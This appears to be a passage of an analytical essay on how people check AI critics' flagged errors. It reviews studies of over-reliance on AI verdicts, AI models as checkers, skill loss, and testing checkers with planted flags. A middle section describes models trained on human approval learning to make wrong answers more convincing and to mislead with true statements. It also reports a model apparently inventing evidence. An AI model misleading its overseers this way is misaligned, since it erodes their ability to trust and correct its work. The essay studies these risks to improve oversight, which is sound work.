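| Subject and model | Model's answers | People alone | After AI answers | After AI critiques | After AI critiques of critiques |
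|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46% | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63% | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7B | 52% | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, 72B | 66% | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People did much better with AI answers than alone, but they could have achieved most of this gain by copying. In English, those who read the larger model's answers got 67% right, and the model itself got 66%. Across all levels, people's accuracy ranged from 1.6 points below to 8.6 points above that of the AI work they read. They were more accurate than the AI in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so they may well have corrected some of its mistakes.

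The differences are small for tests this short. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per test, so a score of about 65% would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. The last column shows that people did worse after reading critiques of critiques than after reading ordinary critiques in three of the four cases. Wen and colleagues expected the opposite, but these drops could also be due to chance.

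Wen and colleagues also removed questions that the model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. The questions it always answered wrongly would have been a harder test of human oversight, because all the AI answers would be wrong and might well support each other. The conclusion that recursive critique "enables effective human oversight of AI" seems too strong for this evidence.

### When models judge proofs

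Some results that people cite for the asymmetry between checking and finding come from tests of AI models, without human checkers. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Each model then judged every step of its own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers see this as a hopeful sign that verifying a solution is easier than producing it.

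A model needs little skill to score higher at judging proof steps than at writing them. Suppose it writes a ten-step proof and gets six steps right. If it then approves every step without reading it, it judges those six correctly, so it scores 60% on both tasks. Catching one mistake without rejecting any correct steps would raise its judging score to 70%.

The grading rules make the gap larger, because any step that depends on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong. If the fourth of ten steps is wrong and the rest depend on it, the model wrote only 30% of the steps correctly. But if it finds that mistake when it rereads the proof, it can reject the fourth step and all later ones and score 100% for judging.

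More importantly, the models had to search each solution for mistakes that nobody had pointed out. Pandit and colleagues therefore compare writing a proof with finding errors in it. They don't compare finding an error with checking one that has already been reported. The result is relevant to how useful critics can become, since critics need to be good at finding errors, but it doesn't show what happens when a person receives a critic's error reports.

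The weaker models approved almost every step. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some ability to solve problems before it can verify solutions, since the best judges were roughly the models that were best at difficult mathematics. If the same is true of people, a checker who knows little mathematics might approve almost any proof. A flag that points to a particular step could help them a lot, but this study doesn't test that.

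In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held for every input but showed it for only one, and a weaker model approved the step. The equation x² = 2x shows why this is a mistake. It holds when x is 2, but when x is 3 the left side is 9 and the right side is 6. Someone given a flag with this explanation might recognise the mistake in the proof even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

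People first had to establish which steps in the study's solutions were correct. This took them over 500 hours for 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review. Most of them had advanced degrees, and all had the official solutions. For comparison, the International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants an average of 90 minutes per problem. The comparison is rough, since contestants are exceptionally good at such problems and still often fail, but it shows that careful judging can take a long time even with an answer key.

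Models aren't always good at judging, either. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues gave a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters one right and one wrong answer to the same question. It chose correctly 55.5% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When both answers were wrong, it reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

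*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, May 2026) examines how models learn facts. It distinguishes three reasons why judging something can be easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku takes more computation than checking the solution, a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and someone may recognise a name they can't recall. The researchers studied only the last, which concerns factual knowledge.

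Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight small models on sentences that stated them. They tested whether the models could produce a fact with questions like "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" and whether the models could verify it with questions like "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" They also asked about wrong cures, so a model couldn't do well by always saying yes.

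All the models learned to verify facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, they also lost the ability to produce the original facts sooner than the ability to verify them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts such as old basketball scores. Guessing explains part of the difference, since a random yes or no is right half the time while a random name is almost never right. But the models often did much better than chance at verifying facts they could hardly ever produce.

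People may well resemble the models in this respect, because psychologists have long studied the difference between recognising and recalling. But that difference concerns memory, and a person checking a flag about a fact can read the source instead of relying on memory.

The study does show a danger in asking another model instead. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a fact and later on a new version with a different answer. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to verify an answer, they often accepted both the old one and the new one. Suppose a report names the current cure and a critic objects, citing the old one. A checker who asked such a model about each answer separately could get a yes both times.

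## How checkers accept false flags and reject true ones

The damage from false confirmations (accepting wrong flags) and false dismissals (rejecting right ones) depends on the critic as well as the checker. A checker whose error rates stay the same can end up with a list of accepted flags that is mostly correct for one critic and mostly false for another.

### How many accepted flags are false

Let p be the critic's precision, a the share of real flags that the checker accepts, and b the share of false flags that the checker accepts. Out of 1,000 flags, 1,000p are real, and the checker accepts 1,000pa of them. The other 1,000(1 − p) are false, and the checker accepts 1,000(1 − p)b of those. Dividing the accepted false flags by all the accepted flags gives:

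share of accepted flags that are false = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of real flags and half of the false ones. If the critic's precision is 85%, the checker accepts about 808 real flags and 75 false ones, so about 8.5% of the accepted flags are false. If the precision is 30%, the checker accepts 285 real flags and 350 false ones, and the share rises to about 55%. The table compares this checker with one who accepts everything and one who is much better at spotting false flags:

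| Critic's precision | Accepts every flag | Accepts 95% of real and 50% of false flags | Accepts 95% of real and 10% of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 8.5% | 2% |
| 60% | 40% | 26% | 7% |
| 30% | 70% | 55% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 83% | 49% |

A weak checker can look skilled when the critic is usually right. If 85% of the critic's flags are correct, someone who accepts every flag unread is right 85% of the time. A manager who reviews the accepted flags and finds few mistakes may credit the checker for accuracy that comes mostly from the critic. The weakness becomes obvious only when a smaller share of the flags are correct, as happens when the same critic moves from rough drafts to work with few errors left.

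A critic with a good overall record can still be wrong often on one type of flag. Suppose 80 of a critic's 100 flags dispute a number, and 76 of these are real. The other 20 are absence claims, of which 9 are real. Overall precision is 85%, and 8.5% of the flags that the first checker accepts are false, as before. But 39% of the absence claims that this checker accepts are false.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

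Good estimates of a and b are scarce because few experiments have asked people to judge flags whose truth was already known. The closest substitutes are experiments in which an AI gives a verdict and explains it.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of four kinds of help or none at all. One kind was an explanation from ChatGPT, which at that time used GPT-3.5. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table splits the claims by whether that verdict was right, including for participants who never saw it:

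| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages, the verdict and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped overall. Participants who read them judged 74% of the claims correctly, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. Participants who read Wikipedia passages did about as well, at 73%, but took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for those who read the explanations. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, participants who read its explanations did worse than those who saw only the claim.

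In these results, a is about 0.87 and b is about 0.65. With 78% of verdicts right, the formula gives an error rate of about 17% among the verdicts people accepted. If they had accepted every verdict, 22% would have been wrong, so checking helped only a little. Participants would have got slightly more claims right by always agreeing with ChatGPT.

Many participants wrote that ChatGPT's explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When they rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and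 was buried in the Bronx.

Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time.

### Sticking with the first answer

Si and colleagues' participants spent only a minute or two on most claims, so more time and a search engine might have helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people both. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated which answer was right, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right; its accuracy was 75%.

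Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. They got 73% to 74% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by copying the model. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answers. This didn't improve their accuracy, although experts had judged that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one of its suggestions was likely to point a layperson in the right direction.

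Part of the explanation may be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who has just read that a flag is right may look for reasons to agree and stop at the first one. Other research suggests that people rely less on AI advice if they decide for themselves first. Recchia and colleagues' participants did make an estimate first, but they may have known too little about the subjects to defend it.

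In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss similar questions with an older model. Participants moved toward the model's answer less when it was wrong, but they ended up 71% accurate, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who had first read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

In 72 conversations, the person reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, the person had gotten the model to contradict itself, pieced together useful information from its replies, or both. Contradictions also helped Si and colleagues' participants, but a model that is consistently wrong doesn't produce them. If newer models contradict themselves less often, people may catch fewer of their remaining mistakes.

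Anchoring, or staying close to the first judgement one hears, can also make checkers look more reliable than they are. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper submitted to the 2025 ICLR conference and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement. But if two checkers start from the same persuasive flag, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had examined the work first.

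Fatigue probably adds to these problems. If 95% of flags are real and each takes ten minutes to check, a checker spends an average of 200 minutes checking for every false flag on the list. After confirming a dozen flags in a row, it is tempting to skim the next one. A review cited by Recchia and colleagues found that people rely more on automated advice when they have a lot to think about. A critic's high precision could therefore raise b, the share of false flags that checkers accept.

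### Evidence and argument

A critic might persuade people less and inform them more if it showed its evidence without arguing for a conclusion. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave readers one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to a question about a long text. The arguments didn't make readers more accurate, but quotations from the text did.

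*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added counter-arguments, written by professional writers. The 16 judges had up to five minutes for each decision. Those who saw only the passage and quotations chose correctly 74.8% of the time, and those who also saw both rounds of arguments chose correctly 72.2% of the time. The difference was not significant. In one example, a writer argued that an alien ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters because its masters wanted them unharmed. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge who hadn't read all of it might find the inference reasonable.

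*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. In the paper's maze example, an AI says there is a way out and draws the path, so anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the drawn path is wrong, but there may still be another way out. The line alone also can't show that a path is the shortest. A description of how the AI weighed different features of the maze would not help someone check whether there is a way out or whether a path is the shortest.

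Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, people working with an AI clearly did better than either could alone, and all five used explanations that made verification possible. None of the other 24 used such explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations made verification possible, and the results were already public when they did so. One of the five successes also looks weaker since Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data. They found that people did worse on factual questions if they exchanged more than one message with the AI. Some of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they knew and copying the AI on the rest.

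Jain and colleagues provide stronger evidence for showing sources without a verdict. They asked people to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, some with help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI fact-checker was right about 60% of the time. When its verdict was right, raters who saw its search results and selected quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When its verdict was wrong, raters who saw this evidence were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm.

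Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, even though the display warned them that the information could be misleading. Raters over-relied on the verdict even when it came with a low confidence score, while showing the verdict alone had no significant effect. Even a low confidence score may therefore make a flag more persuasive.

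The best results came from letting the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and having groups of people with access to its evidence decide the rest by majority vote. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. Practice may account for part of this improvement, since the same division of work later reached 90.3% with more practised raters who had no help. For these raters, seeing the evidence no longer made a difference, and seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning with a confidence score made them less accurate.

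*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that assistance can help without doing obvious harm. On 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence, one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. However, the researchers report that people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

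### Critics that learn what people accept

Some of a critic's false flags will be clumsy, and a careful checker will reject most of those. If training rewards the critic whenever people approve of its flags, it learns to avoid the clumsy ones. It could do this by leaving them out or by making them sound more convincing, without intending to deceive anyone.

Suppose a critic writes 60 real flags and 40 false ones, of which 30 are clumsy and 10 are convincing. The checker accepts 95% of real flags, 10% of clumsy false flags and 90% of convincing ones. Here is what could happen after training:

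| | Precision | Share of flags accepted | False flags accepted | Share of accepted flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 69% | 12 | 17% |
| Critic drops its clumsy flags | 86% | 94% | 9 | 14% |
| Critic makes its clumsy flags convincing | 60% | 93% | 36 | 39% |

People accept about the same share of flags in the last two rows, so a company that tracked only the acceptance rate couldn't tell which outcome had happened. Even the good outcome removes only three of the twelve false flags that used to get through.

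Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in models that answered questions about stories or wrote programs. RLHF is the training on human feedback that led to the first critics. The researchers trained small models with automatic rewards that imitated human judgement. They then had 35 freelancers judge the answers in three minutes each and 10 students judge the programs in ten minutes each. The table shows how often people accepted wrong work, which is the equivalent of b:

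| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests they wrote themselves, which wrong programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain why they accepted wrong ones.

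In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this training. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could judge answers only by how plausible they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gaining reward without becoming more accurate.

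They didn't repeat the human tests or either of the other two training experiments, and they still consider the general risk plausible. The numbers in the table remain good evidence that people can find a model's wrong work more convincing after the model is trained, but they are poor evidence that well-designed training has this effect. The flawed set-up may be more realistic for critics than it first appears, because raters who can't tell whether an obscure flag is true can reward it only for sounding right. Inserting known bugs, as McAleese and colleagues did, gives raters at least one flaw they can judge properly.

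A flag can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, and found that it did more harm to users' decisions after a model had gone through RLHF. A critic might correctly report that 12 of 60 patients left a trial, but omit that the researchers included all 60 in their analysis. A checker who confirms each sentence but doesn't read the analysis would accept the flag.

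### Why people reject true flags

The same three numbers give the share of rejected flags that are real:

share of rejected flags that are real = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

When a checker accepts 95% of real flags and half of the false ones, only 4% of the flags they reject are real if the critic's precision is 30%, but 36% are real if it is 85%. With a good critic, accepted flags are mostly correct and rejected ones are worth rechecking. By the formula, an estimated 57% of the verdicts people rejected in Si and colleagues' experiment were right.

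Some people reject a flag because they don't understand it, as Coverity's users did with complicated bug reports. Leaving out the explanation can make this worse. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw only the evidence relied less on wrong verdicts than raters who saw everything, but they also missed more right ones. A team that removes a critic's arguments to prevent false confirmations may therefore get more false dismissals.

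Other flags are right but badly argued or worded. Fok and Weld point out that people may reject a correct answer because the AI gives a wrong reason for it. People may also reject a well-reasoned flag if its wording is too cautious. Si and colleagues' study included the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. ChatGPT listed nine tours and wrote that the evidence did not support eleven. A participant who had seen a couple of tours mentioned in the passages judged the claim true anyway. A plain statement that the claim was false might have worked better.

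A flag can also contradict something the checker believes. When participants who had only ChatGPT's explanation rejected a correct one, they most often relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One remembered touring the prison on Alcatraz, so they accepted a false claim that it had a music room for well-behaved inmates. Authors who check flags on their own work may be especially likely to trust their beliefs over a flag, because they have already decided the work is right. Most of the mathematicians who had accepted a calculus argument also kept their verdict after seeing an objection to it. But authors often know things an outsider doesn't, such as which statistical correction they used, so their objections to a flag may be right. It helps if they can point to the line, test or source that shows the flag is wrong.

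A checker who isn't sure can also leave a flag undecided. Parrish and colleagues let their judges decline to answer, and later changed the payments so that answering made sense only if a judge was at least 75% sure, up from 60%. Among judges who saw the first round of arguments, wrong answers fell from 20.4% to 13.3%, but correct ones also fell from 72.8% to 60.6%. Losing almost two correct answers for each mistake avoided isn't worthwhile when someone is tidying a draft, but could be if accepting a false flag would mean rewriting code that works.

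## Which skills a checker must keep, and how to test them

Different kinds of flag take different skills to check, so someone who can build curl and run a reproducer may be unable to follow a proof. The table lists the minimum skills for each kind of flag. "Alone" means without an AI opinion on whether the flag is right.

| Kind of flag | What the checker must do alone | What ordinary tools can do | When to pass it on |
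|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed bug | Read the reproducer, say what correct behaviour would look like, explain the result | Build and run the program, detect memory errors, search the code | The documentation doesn't say what the program should do, or the dispute is about severity |
| Disputed source or quotation | Read the passage in context and compare it with the claim | Find the source, search its text, translate it | The verdict depends on a technical term, or nobody can get the full text |
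| Absence claim | Think of other names for the missing item, judge whether something similar counts | Search every file | The item is missing, but the checker doesn't know whether the work needed it |
| Objection to a proof or argument | Restate the disputed step, choose a case that tests it | Calculate the case | The checker can only repeat the objection in the critic's words |
| Disputed number or statistic | Find out how the authors calculated it, choose the right formula | Do the arithmetic | The authors used an unfamiliar correction, or the answer depends on unpublished data |
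| Claim that a method falls below standard | Find comparable work and judge whether it really is comparable | Search the literature | Always, unless the checker knows the field |

The tools produce results, but the checker has to choose what to ask for and decide what the results mean.

### Skills that every flag needs

To check any flag, a checker must be able to restate the claim, say what would refute it, and admit when they can't tell. One flag from Kim and colleagues' study requires all three skills. A paper reported that its device took 800 measurements a second. Gemini 3.0 Pro objected that the code supplied with the paper limited the rate to about two a second, so nobody could use that code to reproduce the results.

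The restated claim is only that the supplied code can't produce the reported measurements, not that the authors invented their data or even that they used this code. A second program in the paper's files that measured fast enough would refute it. Writing this down before looking helps guard against confirmation bias. If the files contain no such program, the checker can confirm the flag, but should say that they still can't tell which code the authors ran in the laboratory.

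Two scientists accepted this flag, but GPT-5.4, which Kim and colleagues tested as a checker, rejected it because the authors might have used different code. That possibility doesn't refute the claim.

Checkers can admit uncertainty more easily if the form has an option for it. Kim and colleagues let scientists answer only yes or no when judging correctness. One scientist accepted four flags without being an expert in the analysis, and an "I can't tell" option would have suited that scientist.

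### How much expertise is enough

People could reasonably take three positions on who should check flags. The most cautious is that a checker needs full expertise in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected to a battery paper that reported Coulombic efficiencies above 100%, meaning that a battery appeared to give back more charge than it had received. Two specialists considered the flag not significant, because values slightly above 100% are a well-known quirk of the measurement. An outsider would probably have thought the values were a serious error.

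However, few people have full expertise. Kim and colleagues matched scientists to papers by subfield, yet some flags still concerned methods the scientist didn't know. If a specialist must check every flag, AI critics also become much less appealing.

A second position is that a narrower skill of checking is enough. A careful reader who knows no atmospheric science can find a calibration that a critic overlooked, and a programmer can run a reproducer for a project they have never worked on. But these checkers also have to recognise which flags are beyond them, which can be difficult. For example, the flag about the missing table in the particle physics paper looked as if it could be checked just by reading.

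The narrow skill therefore works best with a rule for passing flags on, such as the one in the last column of the table. Both kinds of flag are common among the scientists' complaints. Noticing that a critic doesn't know the norms of the field usually takes a specialist, but a patient non-specialist can often find something that a critic called missing.

The third position is that AI models can do most of the checking while people examine a sample. This would save experts a lot of time, but whether it is safe depends on how well the models check.

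### AI models as checkers

Kim and colleagues gave three models the 908 flags that two scientists had each rated. The models could open the paper, its figures and its code, run programs and search the web, but they couldn't see the published version. The table shows how often each model agreed with the scientists about whether a flag was correct.

| Checker | Agreement with first expert | Agreement with second expert | Average |
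|---|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 82.9% | 82.2% |
| Accepting every flag (calculated) | | | 88.9% |

Claude agreed with the first expert slightly more often than the second expert did, but this doesn't show that it checks flags as well as a human. The experts accepted 88.9% of flags on average, so a program that accepted every flag without reading it would have agreed with them more often than any of the models did. The models clearly have some skill, since they rejected many flags that deserved rejection.

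The flags on which both experts agreed are more informative. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 that both rejected (36%) and rejected 41 of the 743 that both accepted (about 6%). Kim and colleagues analysed only GPT-5.4's mistakes in this way, so there are no such figures for Claude. GPT-5.4 may have made more mistakes than these 54, because its agreement rates imply about 97 on the same flags.

Kim and colleagues think GPT-5.4 mistook technical detail for correctness in the 13 flags it wrongly accepted. One flag called a statistical method "internally inconsistent and statistically unsound" because the paper set out one calculation and then used a simpler one. GPT-5.4 accepted the flag, although the simpler calculation is a standard shortcut. GPT-5.4 also accepted the false claim that the air-quality paper ignored a known bias. As evidence, it cited an irrelevant confidence interval whose lower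 end was above its upper end. Kim and colleagues suspect it made up the interval.

Ten of GPT-5.4's 13 mistakes involved flags written by AI critics. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5.4 is more lenient towards AI-written flags, but it is weak evidence. The agreement rates and kappas for AI and human flags imply that AI critics wrote about 25 of the 36 flags that both experts rejected. If GPT-5.4 had been equally lenient towards AI and human flags, about nine of its 13 mistakes would have involved AI flags anyway. The count does show that an AI checker fails to stop many of the false flags that AI critics produce.

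In all 41 wrong rejections, GPT-5.4 found something in the paper that partly answered the flag and treated it as a full answer. For example, a human reviewer asked a paper to report the number of subjects consistently, either in the text or in the figure captions. GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper usually gave the numbers somewhere. Earlier verdicts could also affect later ones. The reviews of a paper about a silicon LED apparently included comments meant for a different paper, and GPT-5.4 then also rejected comments from the same reviewer that were about the LED.

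Using several AI checkers may not help much, because they tend to agree. Any two of the three models gave the same verdict on correctness 89% to 92% of the time. They agreed on how much a flag mattered 85% to 89% of the time, while the two experts agreed on this only 60% of the time. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the experts'.

This difference matters when a model replaces the experts altogether. Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark in which an AI checker decides what share of a critic's flags are correct, significant and well supported. Here are its results next to the scientists' ratings of the same three critics, both averaged by paper:

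| Critic | Share approved by scientists | Share approved by AI checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The comparison is rough, because the benchmark leaves out four papers and may use newly written reviews. The AI checker was also instructed to call a flag significant if fixing the problem would improve the paper at all, which is a low bar. Even so, the AI checker's results make GPT-5.2 look far more reliable than the scientists' judgments do.

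### Why AI checkers still depend on people

These differences could be noticed only because the scientists had given their own verdicts. A model's rate of agreement with people is only as good as those people's judgement. If the scientists had asked a chatbot whether each flag was right, the models would probably have agreed with them more often, and the result would have looked like progress. The test also has to be repeated for new critics, new kinds of work and new AI checkers, each time with people who can judge flags unaided.

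A person who rechecks a sample of an AI checker's work will underestimate its error rate if they miss false flags. Suppose an AI checker accepts 1,000 flags, 60 of which are false, and a person rechecks 100 of them. The sample will contain about six false flags. If the person accepts 65% of false flags, as participants in Si and colleagues' experiment did with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, they will catch about two and report that about 2% of the accepted flags are false, when the real figure is 6%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the person would miss the same share of false flags in it.

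Sampling could still save a lot of work where a wrong verdict does little harm. But it can't fully replace skilled checkers, and people who check only a few flags a week get less practice.

### Do these skills survive regular AI use?

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes two ways AI could leave people less skilled. Experts may get worse because they stop practising, and novices may never get good.

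The best evidence about novices comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, so they were novices only with Trio. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask a GPT-4o-based assistant that was able to write the whole solution. All then took a quiz without AI.

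The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, and they were not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors in code. These questions are the most similar to checking a claimed bug. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this result is less certain than the overall one. They think people learned from dealing with errors themselves. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer who used it.

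How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who repeatedly asked it to debug or verify their code averaged 24% and were the slowest group. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and weaker programmers may have asked for more help with debugging. Still, the pattern supports the rule that checkers may ask a model for explanations but not for verdicts.

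The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show what happens over months of work. The assistant in it also wrote code instead of criticising it. A critic leaves the programmer to write the code and run into errors, but may point out some of them before the programmer can notice them. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior developers said they learned less deeply with AI, but these are their own impressions, not test results.

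Evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the patients or the season could also explain the change, since the study did not assign AI at random.

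A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after it was withdrawn, a difference that could easily be chance. But the trial's margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

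We can't learn much about checking from either colonoscopy study, because the doctors had to find growths that nobody had pointed out. Someone could get worse at finding growths and remain good at judging a spot that the AI has marked. A more relevant study would have people check flags with AI verdicts for several months, then test them on flags without verdicts. Until somebody runs such a study, a team can't assume that its checkers have kept their skills, but it can test them.

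### Testing checkers with planted flags

A planted flag is one that somebody secretly adds to a checker's normal list, already knowing whether it is true. Some planted flags must be false, to test whether the checker accepts them, and others must be true, because otherwise a checker who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The results estimate how often the checker accepts true flags and how often they accept false ones, and these two rates determine how many accepted flags are false.

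A perfect score on a short test proves less than one might expect. If a checker accepts false flags at a rate b, the chance that they reject all n false flags in a test is:

(1 − b)ⁿ

If a checker rejects all 30 false flags in a test, we can be 95% confident only that they accept fewer than about 10% of false flags. A checker who accepts 9.5% of them would still have a 5% chance of rejecting all 30. Lowering the limit to 5% takes a perfect score on 59 false flags. Dividing 3 by the number of false flags gives a quick approximation of the limit.

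The test has to be longer if the checker makes mistakes. This table shows how many planted false flags are needed for 95% confidence that the checker's rate is below a given limit:

| False flags accepted in the test | To show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The same numbers apply to the share of planted true flags that a checker wrongly rejects. At ten minutes per flag, a test with 59 flags of each sort takes almost 20 hours, so it makes sense to spread it over several weeks of normal work. The result covers only the kinds of flag in the test. Someone who rejects 59 false flags about citations may still accept a false flag about a memory error.

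The team should also decide in advance how to count "I can't tell". A checker who gives this answer to all 59 false flags has accepted none of them, but hasn't shown that they can check anything. The team could report undecided flags separately and see whether they are the ones that needed a specialist.

A planted-flag test also needs supervision, because otherwise it could measure the skill of the checker's chatbot instead of the checker's own. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings. The researchers solved the problem by switching to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

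### How realistic planted flags must be

Airports have long tested security officers in this way. Bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that officers get little practice at spotting them, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons to some bags on the screen. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require it and that it helps identify officers who miss too many threats. In Britain, the Department for Transport publishes a list of approved images.

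A checker who works with a good critic rarely sees a false flag. Planting false flags makes them more common, and the checker can learn from each mistake if someone reveals the answer soon afterwards. But a checker who expects to be tested may be more careful than usual, so their score may overstate how well they worked before the tests began.

Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that the projected images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. A screener might spot a strange edge around the gun instead of the gun itself. Planted flags can have the same problem. If a person writes them in short sentences and the critic writes in long ones, a checker can learn to recognize the planted flags by sentence length without checking what they claim. A false flag that names a nonexistent function is also too easy if the critic no longer makes such mistakes.

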